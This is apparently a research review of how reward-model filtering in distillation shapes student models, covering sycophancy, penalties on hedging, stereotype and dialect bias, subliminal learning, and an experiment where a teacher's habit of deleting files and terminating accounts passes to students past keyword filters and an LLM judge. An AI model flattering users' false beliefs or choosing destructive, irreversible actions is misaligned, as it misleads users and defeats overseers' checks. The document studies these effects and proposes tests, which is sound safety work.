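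### Siding with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues tested for it in the five reward models from their length experiments, using multiple-choice questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then had the user suggest an answer in the prompt by adding a line such as "I think the answer is 12".

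| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2, 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column of figures should be 0% and the second 100%, because each reward model had already ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. The second column is unexpectedly lower. The V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong answer about 11% of the time when given a correct suggestion. Some of the errors in the first column may therefore come from scores that shift whenever the prompt changes, rather than from a preference for agreement.

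The rates also depend on the subject. The same V2 model preferred the user's wrong answer on 51% of grade-school maths questions but only 12% of the factual questions in PlausibleQA.

Best-of-N selection can make a mostly honest teacher's data more sycophantic. Suppose users state a false belief in their prompts, and the teacher goes along with it in 10% of its responses. Suppose also that the reward model prefers agreement on 31% of these prompts and prefers a correction on the rest. On that 31%, the filter keeps an agreeing response if even one appears among the N:

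share of agreeing responses kept ≈ 0.31 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ)

The share is 13% for best-of-5 and 25% for best-of-16, compared with 10% for random selection. A reward model that always preferred the correction would bring it close to zero.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias towards agreement as they had for length, by deleting the direction in the reward model's activations that separates agreement from disagreement. On mixed reasoning tasks, this cut how often the V2 model built on Qwen3-8B sided with a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model got wrong on its own, it also accepted a correct suggestion less often, down from 57.0% to 16.8%. With the Ai2 model on grade-school maths, both measures got worse.

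Removing a reward model's bonus for agreeing with the user can fix some errors and cause others. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to the answer it rates as correct and 3 points to any answer that agrees with the user. If the user is wrong and the reward model is right, the agreeing answer wins by 3 to 2, and removing the bonus fixes the error. If the user is right and the reward model is wrong, the right answer wins only because of the bonus, so removing it causes an error. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, but a single direction for agreement doesn't show when to trust that evidence.

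### Penalising "I'm not sure"

Fein and colleagues also compared plain answers ("The answer is 12") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"). A reward model that can do the task should rank plain correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers.

None of the five models came close to this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points:

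| Reward model | Fall in accuracy, in points | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Ai2, 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |

Overall, all five models also preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B chose the hedged version 2.4% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 0.7% on grade-school maths. The one exception was the Ai2 model, which chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA.

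A reward model that penalizes hedging can filter out most of a teacher's admissions of doubt. Suppose a teacher always gets a certain set of questions wrong, but hedges in 60% of its responses to them. If the reward model always scores a plain wrong answer above a hedged one, best-of-5 keeps a hedged response only when all five are hedged, which happens about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

| Responses kept | Random selection | Best-of-5 |
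|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong, hedged | 180 | 23 |
| Wrong, stated plainly | 120 | 277 |

The data are 70% correct either way, so a developer who measures only accuracy would miss that the number of confident errors has more than doubled. An answer checker would remove the confident errors, but it would also remove the honest hedges, leaving the student no examples of how to respond when it doesn't know.

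Filtering is one source of pressure toward overconfident answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary training and benchmarks also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

The penalty on hedged answers was easier to correct than sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates hedged from plain answers, the penalty nearly disappeared, and the models' average score on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1.

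The corrected scores also depended on whether each reward model could identify the correct answer. Before the correction, the V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B preferred the plain version of a correct general-knowledge answer almost every time, even when it could not identify that answer as correct. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version for 65% of the answers it could identify as correct and 34% of those it could not.

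The effect carried over modestly to ordinary responses. In 257 cases on RewardBench 2, the correction changed which response scored higher. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, averaging 3.29 for the newly preferred responses and 2.40 for those they replaced.

A related experiment shows that the correction can also remove a useful preference. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how well the reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the V2 model built on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama-3.1-8B, because that model's preference for confidence already carried useful information. Removing only half of each direction left the Llama-based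 model's correlation unchanged, so a developer would need to tune the strength of the correction for each reward model.

### Stereotypes about gender, work, race and religion

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models for social bias and examined five closely, including ArmoRM and the first-generation 8-billion-parameter Skywork model (v0.2). One of their tests used StereoSet, which gives a short context and two sentences that could follow it. One sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The researchers report log-odds, which convert to these percentages for the Skywork model:

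| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Chose the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

ArmoRM chose the stereotype in 67% of the gender pairs and 61% of the profession pairs. The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. The religion figure comes from 78 pairs, so it could be chance.

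Another test, WinoGender, uses pairs of sentences about people at work that differ only in a pronoun. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while ArmoRM was almost evenly split. ArmoRM looks the least biased of the five models on this test, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

The score differences suggest that a pronoun could affect filtering more with the Skywork model than with ArmoRM. For a typical occupation, changing the pronoun moved the Skywork model's score by about 1.25 points and ArmoRM's by about 0.002. In Nadaf's measurements, the average gap between a more and a less helpful response was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. The pronoun's effect was therefore about a fifth of a typical quality gap for Skywork and a fortieth for ArmoRM. If a teacher wrote several similar stories about a surgeon, which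 one the Skywork model scored highest could depend on the surgeon's gender.

Developers can't avoid these biases just by picking a reward model that ranks higher on benchmarks. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had these rank correlations with the social tests:

| Measure | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical questions | 0.80 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 |
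| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Size of gender bias on WinoGender | −0.09 |

Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 showed a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes and none showed the reverse. The correlations for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models, and they vanish within a single family.

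A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant answers. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes the most of the five models, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. A filter that did this with real responses would keep some that were off topic. However, the figure fell to about 13% when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, so the test's format may partly explain the result.

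### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 4 points when rule-based programs rewrote 1,843 RewardBench items in the dialect. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of a response higher than the dialect version, even when the prompt was in the dialect.

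These results may overstate the bias, because the reward models could be penalising awkward rewriting rather than the dialect itself. In an earlier evaluation, people rated the naturalness of one rewriting program's output at only 3.01 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs written by people, slightly more reward models preferred the dialect than the mainstream version. But most of those pairs came from Twitter and had no prompt, so they are quite unlike the responses a reward model normally scores.

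It is also unclear which dialect, if either, a reward model should prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer who wants a student model to reply in African American Language when asked should check that the filter keeps such replies.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) changed the dialect of the question instead and kept the answer the same. Ten reward models, some of them from the Skywork series, tended to score answers to algorithm problems higher when the question was in standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems higher when it was in the dialect. The effects were at most a quarter of a standard deviation. They can't directly affect best-of-N selection, because all the candidates answer the same question. Pooled selection could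 discard more prompts in one dialect than the other, though a bias this small and inconsistent would probably matter less than other differences between prompts.

### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models get some of their preferences from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high. Those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work, one reward model had scored "Freedom" highest and another "Love", although both came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data.

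To test whether training removes the difference, the researchers trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same 77,000 Skywork v0.2 pairs. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. About 100,000 pairs from a different dataset closed most of it, but a gap between Qwen and the other two families remained. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strongly, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

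These experiments used far fewer pairs than the 26 million used to train Skywork V2, so they can't show whether its Llama and Qwen versions differ in the same way. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a reward model would rank two long replies to someone deciding whether to move away from their family for a job. A developer could test this by scoring the same advice responses with reward models from two base families and reading the ones on which the models disagree most.

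### Missing false details and wrong steps

RM-Bench's normal comparisons, in which both responses have the same style, show how well reward models notice small errors. *Patterning in Practice* lists these scores:

| Reward model | Accuracy when style is the same |
|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, 27B | 71.9% |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 85.7% |
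| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% |

The first-generation models miss more than 25% of the errors even when style can't skew their scores. The V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B misses 5%, and its experimental V2-40M version misses about 3%.

A teacher's own mistakes may be harder for a reward model to catch than errors planted for a test. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes both ordinary answers from language models and answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary ones. A reward model that catches most planted errors could therefore still pass many of the errors in a real distillation dataset.

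In mathematics, a reward model may check whether a solution hangs together more than whether it answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this with maths reward models, including Skywork-o1 models that score each step of a solution. These are separate from the Skywork models in the earlier sections. The researchers removed the question and had a small Skywork-o1 model choose among 16 solutions from a Qwen maths model:

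| Selection | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% |
| Best-of-16, with the question | 66.5% |
| Best-of-16, without the question | 66.1% |

About four-fifths of the filter's benefit remained when the reward model scored solutions without the problem, because a written solution usually repeats the problem's important facts. The reward model did use the problem when it was included, since changing the problem's numbers sharply altered the scores. Still, the filter relied heavily on whether a solution looked well constructed, so it might accept a neat solution to the wrong problem if the teacher model misread the original.

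Distillation makes answers harder to judge, since the teacher is often stronger than the reward model. Most evidence on this is indirect. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) measured how well eight open Llama and Qwen models solved maths problems and how well they judged other models' solutions, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two abilities. These were general language models rather than trained reward models, and larger models tend to be better at both tasks, so the result doesn't prove that a weak solver must be a weak judge.

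The closest direct evidence comes from a benchmark by Zhou, Li and colleagues. On maths solutions written by strong reasoning models, ordinary reward models were much less accurate judges than models that reasoned before judging. A small reward model that outputs a score immediately cannot work through a long proof first. For such material, an answer checker or a judge that reasons is the safer filter.

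For factual claims, a developer can also give an LLM judge an explicit order of priorities. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes the principle that any response with an invented detail should rank below one without, whatever their style or length. In its example, "cocoa beans" is a better answer to a question about the main ingredient of chocolate than a long essay that adds coconut oil. The judge can apply this rule only if it recognises the error.

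### From test questions to long responses

Many of these tests use answers of a few words or a single sentence, while a distillation dataset may contain responses of several thousand tokens. Little besides a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" can change the score of a one-line answer, but a similar phrase may have a much smaller effect in a long medical answer, where the rest of the content also affects the score. But a long answer also has room for many hedges, and a teacher can agree with a user in subtler ways than repeating their suggestion. The percentages above therefore can't be used to predict how many responses a filter would misjudge.

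A reward model's score also depends on how the test is worded. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests of everyday moral judgment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the right option in 39.4% of pairs with their standard prompt and 99.6% with a prompt that explained the task. The low score therefore came from the prompt format, not a lack of moral knowledge. Distillation prompts usually make the task clear, so tests with vague prompts may understate how well a reward model would perform in use.

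Pairwise tests can overstate how well a reward model chooses from larger sets. In their benchmark of stylistic requests, Zhou and Li found that the V2 model built on Qwen3-8B picked the fitting response in 70.0% of pairs but 49.2% of sets of four. The fitting response must outscore every alternative, so with 16 candidates the model has 15 chances to make a mistake.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) describes a test closer to distillation data. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 respond to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted a false fact or a harmful passage at different points in one version, and a harmless passage at the same point in the version that should score higher, so that length would not reveal which was better.

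A developer could run the same kind of test on the teacher's own long responses, adding a user's mistaken belief to some prompts and replacing a justified hedge with a flat claim in some responses. For factual errors, the teacher's real mistakes, found by a person or program, would be better than planted ones, which may be too easy to detect.

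## Experiments on what students pick up from filtered data

A flaw in a reward model matters for distillation only if it changes the student. The filter may favour responses with a bad trait, so the student trains on more of them. Or the teacher may have a bad trait that the filter doesn't detect, and the student may learn it from data that passed the filter.

### When a biased scorer chooses the training data

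The most direct test of a filter's own bias would be to train one student on responses that ArmoRM or a Skywork model selected and another on a random sample from the same pool, then compare how often each pads, flatters or overuses bold text. No published study appears to have done this for flattery or formatting. Experiments with ArmoRM's selections have mostly reported win rates. Yu and colleagues found that RIP made one student's answers slightly shorter, but RIP selects prompts rather than responses.

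Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, came closest, using best-of-5 selection with a deliberately biased scorer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the model scored each continuation with two prompts, one saying that it loved a certain animal and one neutral:

score = log p(numbers | animal prompt) − log p(numbers | neutral prompt)

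A continuation scores 0.6 if its log probability is −20.0 under the animal prompt and −20.6 under the neutral one. The researchers kept the highest-scoring continuation of each sequence and fine-tuned the first copy on up to 10,000 of them. That copy had written the numbers without any bias, so the preference could only be passed on through the scorer's choices.

The table shows how often each student gave the target animal a higher probability than a control student did, across many versions of a question about its favourite animal. A result of 50% would mean no effect.

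| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring continuations | 66% | 98% | 72% |
| SFT on the lowest-scoring continuations | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| DPO, highest over lowest | 80% | 96% | 44% |
| DPO, lowest over highest | 2% | 4% | 28% |

Selection alone therefore passed on the scorer's preference, although SFT changed the students' answer probabilities only slightly. For cats and lions, the gap between students trained in the two directions was 6 to 11 times as large with DPO as with SFT. A second round of selection and SFT widened the SFT gap by 42% to 65%.

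The result depends on how the scorer works. When the judge instead chose between two continuations by naming one, the preference did not transfer in the intended direction. Neither version of the experiment exactly matches a reward model, which computes its score from internal activations but is trained to rate the quality of answers.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when a judge's scores drove reinforcement learning. Their students had 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote only numbers or invented words. When the judge was made from the student's own base model, an animal preference transferred to the student in 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge, text type and animal pair. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family, or with 8-billion-parameter judges in the 16 combinations they tried. The effects were also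 small. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers shifted the student's implied choices about its own manner by at most one percentage point.

These judges also scored text by its likelihood. The results suggest that a scorer related to the student can pass on an irrelevant preference, but they don't show how strongly ArmoRM would influence a Llama student.

### Sycophancy from ordinary preference pairs

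A method called logit-linear selection comes closer to flattery and uses ordinary conversations. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced it to study what a dataset really teaches. It gives each preference pair a weight:

weight = (log-probability gap with a biasing prompt) − (log-probability gap without it)

The gap is the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If a prompt that encourages sycophancy raises the gap from 0.5 to 0.9, the pair's weight is the increase, 0.4, even if neither response contains flattery.

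*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to 740,000 public preference pairs, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to compute the weights. It reports that DPO on 25,000 selected pairs, about 3% of the total, made several student models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did. A similar selection made students more misaligned.

Small effects can add up. Suppose each pair pushes the student towards flattery by 0.01 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. Nobody could detect the push in a single pair, but over 25,000 independent pairs the pushes total about 250 units, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, to about 158. Lecture notes from MIT describe the result as amplifying tendencies the model already had, rather than teaching it something new.

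The researchers chose these pairs specifically to instil a trait. A reward model that mildly favours agreement, as several do, would select for sycophancy more weakly and less consistently. The experiment shows that selection can make a student more sycophantic, but not how much filtering with a particular reward model would.

### From warmer wording to false agreement

A filter that favours a seemingly harmless style, such as warmth, could also make the student model flatter users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that fine-tuning on warmer conversation alone made models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

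The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses. GPT-4o rewrote each response to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses and tested them on factual and medical questions, with and without a false belief stated by the user.

The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' when users stated no belief, and 11 points higher when users stated a false one. The 40% is a relative increase, so it is consistent with the 11-point difference if the original models went along with the user a little over a quarter of the time.

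Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Three models trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point effect only to 7.0. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests mostly stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

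The most worrying detail for filtering is that the rewrites were supposed to keep the facts intact, yet the student learned more from them than warm wording. The researchers checked only a sample of 50, but if the rest were similar, an answer checker would have passed nearly all the training data.

But rewriting every response changes warmth much more than selecting among existing responses does. If a reward model's scores correlated with warmth at 0.2 within each prompt, best-of-5 selection would raise average warmth by only about 0.23 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether reward models prefer warmth, or whether such a small shift would increase false agreement.

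The harm may also depend on how developers build the data. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in refusals of plainly harmful requests. Cheung and Yang propose pairing disagreeable user messages with warm, calming replies, which could teach a student to be kind without giving in.

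Correcting a filter's length bias might also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors had been judged in the wrong by other users. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a filter that penalises length could favour them. However, sycophancy did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues used a length penalty in a reinforcement learning experiment.

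### Subliminal learning

Even a filter with no bias of its own can miss a trait that the teacher already has. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
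2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The student trains on the remaining numbers with ordinary SFT, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model. One hypothesis is that a language model's internal representations link unrelated tokens, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. A student built on the same model would have the same accidental links.

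Much of the signal seems to come from a few tokens in each response. Teachers with different traits usually predict the same next token, and earlier work found that ignoring the tokens where they diverge during training weakened the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a biased prompt than under a neutral one. In data from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens per response accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference. A reward model that scores helpfulness is not designed to detect these tokens.

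Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the addition's size, or rank, was 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the 8.9% baseline. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Removing the system prompt used in training also lowered the rank-32 figure to 12.9%.

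Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, but Ibrahim and colleagues say the service trains all the weights. If it does, LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

### Passing on a habit of deleting things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file or terminating an account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as generating reports.

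A keyword filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, such as "delet\*" and "purg\*". The researchers trained a student from the same Llama model on the remaining plans. They tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a reversible action like archiving.

Two control students helped separate the habit from the general effects of fine-tuning. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a format-matched teacher, which was trained on the same tasks as the destructive teacher but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The researchers also ran a test in which the agent could investigate before acting and its actions took effect.

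| Model | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the single-turn increase came from learning to act immediately. That part nearly disappeared when agents could investigate first, but the destructive teacher's student remained far above both controls.

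Results varied widely between runs. The 35.5% figure is the average of three runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. All three were above the baseline, but three runs are too few to estimate the typical effect precisely.

Dang and colleagues then added an LLM judge and told it to flag any hint of destruction and to reject a plan if unsure. In a small test, it caught all five destructive plans, none of which contained the filtered keywords. On the real training data, it removed one of 1,200 plans, which contained a tool call that the keyword filter had missed. Transfer did not fall after the audit, averaging 41.8%.

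### How the surviving prompts could carry the habit

The keyword filter discarded far more of the destructive teacher's plans than of the controls', from which it removed at most three of 400. The losses also differed between runs:

| Run | Plans kept, of 400 | Prompts with a surviving plan, of 60 | Student's destructive-first rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 22 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 245 | 52 | 8.8% |
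| 3 | 127 | 38 | 37.8% |

The runs in which the filter removed the most data produced the most destructive students. One possible reason is that the selection of prompts that remain carries information about the teacher.

Suppose a teacher responds to requests about old session data with plans to purge it, but responds normally to requests about server load. The filter removes the purge plans. Every remaining plan is harmless, but the student sees no examples of handling old data carefully. Someone who knew the full list of prompts could infer the teacher's habit from which ones are missing.

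A filter that grades each plan separately cannot detect gaps in the filtered data. A plan for checking server load gets the same grade whether or not the filter removed the plans about old data. An auditor could therefore approve every example and still miss a pattern the filter created.

The evidence does not support lost data as the whole explanation for the transfer. With 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the filter kept most of the data, but the students still chose destructive actions first 33.1% and 22.8% of the time, compared with baselines of 3.8% and 6.6%. The link between lost data and transfer was not statistically significant across ten conditions (p = 0.109). The link could also arise because the filter removes more plans from more destructive teachers, and those teachers influence their students more.

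Individual plans seem to contain some trace of the teacher too. Dang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish the destructive teacher's surviving plans from those of a format-matched control teacher on the same prompts. Given a random plan from each, the classifiers identified the destructive teacher's 85% to 88% of the time from phrasing alone. Yet the destructive teacher's surviving plans chose less consequential actions than the control's, so a student that copied the visible actions should have become more cautious. The researchers could not identify what passed on the habit.

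### Would a reward model have stopped it?

Dang and colleagues tested keyword rules and an LLM judge, not reward models. Like those filters, ArmoRM and the Skywork models score each prompt-response pair separately, so they can't detect patterns across a dataset. They were trained to predict which answers people or other models prefer, not to recognise traces of a particular teacher's habits. The LLM judge found almost nothing even though it was checking for destructive intent, so a general reward model would probably do no better.

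The first part of the argument is sound, but the rest depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N keeps a response to every prompt, whereas a threshold can leave some prompts with no response, as the keyword filter did.

Best-of-N has a more obvious weakness, however, because it keeps one plan from each group even when the keyword filter would reject all of them. In the first run, the filter rejected 84% of the teacher's plans. If that rate were the same for every prompt, the filter would reject all five plans in 42% of best-of-5 groups (0.84⁵). The student could then learn the habit from plans that show it openly. A developer would need to remove destructive plans as well, which would bring back the gaps.

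A reward model might also reduce transfer by accident. The destructive teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model's. In a pool of several teachers' responses, a reward model that favours fuller answers would discard many of the short plans. But the control teachers wrote in the same short style, so the filter would be rejecting plans because of their style, not because they were dangerous.

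Reward-model filtering would therefore plausibly fail to stop subliminal learning, but nobody appears to have tested this. A researcher could repeat Dang and colleagues' experiment with three datasets of equal size, one selected at random, one by ArmoRM and one by a Skywork V2 model, after applying the same keyword filter to each pool. The main difficulty would be the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 25.6 points. If that stayed the same, the researcher would need about 33 runs per filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a filter that halved the 35.5% rate.

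### Changing the base model and testing for the trait

Using a teacher and student with different base models should reduce the risk, but it doesn't eliminate it. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans, it chose a destructive action first 25.5% of the time, compared with a baseline of 16.2%. This increase of 9 points was much smaller than the Llama student's 34, and one of the three runs fell below the baseline. Logit-linear selection also passed traits to different student models. Students sometimes learn better from a related teacher, so changing the base model can also make distillation less effective.

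Testing the student's behaviour is more direct because it doesn't require knowing how the student acquired the trait, but the tests have to include situations where the trait can appear. The destructive students scored about as well as the original model on general knowledge, science and mathematics, and they nearly always obeyed prompts that explicitly forbade destruction. They were destructive mainly when the instructions left the choice open.

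A useful test set would therefore include ambiguous tasks, prompts in which users state false beliefs, and questions that the student can't answer. Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing with both the system prompts used in training and those planned for deployment, because changing the prompt can hide a trait. The developer should also test the exact model it plans to release, since another run of the same pipeline may produce a model that behaves very differently.

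Such tests can find only the traits that a developer thinks to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* partly addresses this with SALVE, a method for describing a dataset's hidden effects in words. SALVE detected the sycophancy and misalignment that logit-linear selection had introduced into the preference data, so developers could use it to help choose which traits to test for in a student.

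Testing the teacher before training a student could prevent some of these problems. Dang and colleagues aimed for teachers that chose deletion in at least 80% of relevant test tasks, so a short behavioural test would have exposed them. The filter's rejection rate would have been another warning in the 8-billion-parameter runs, because a teacher doing routine office tasks should not mention destructive actions in 39% to 84% of its plans. A developer who sees such a rate should investigate the teacher instead of simply training on the plans that pass the filter.
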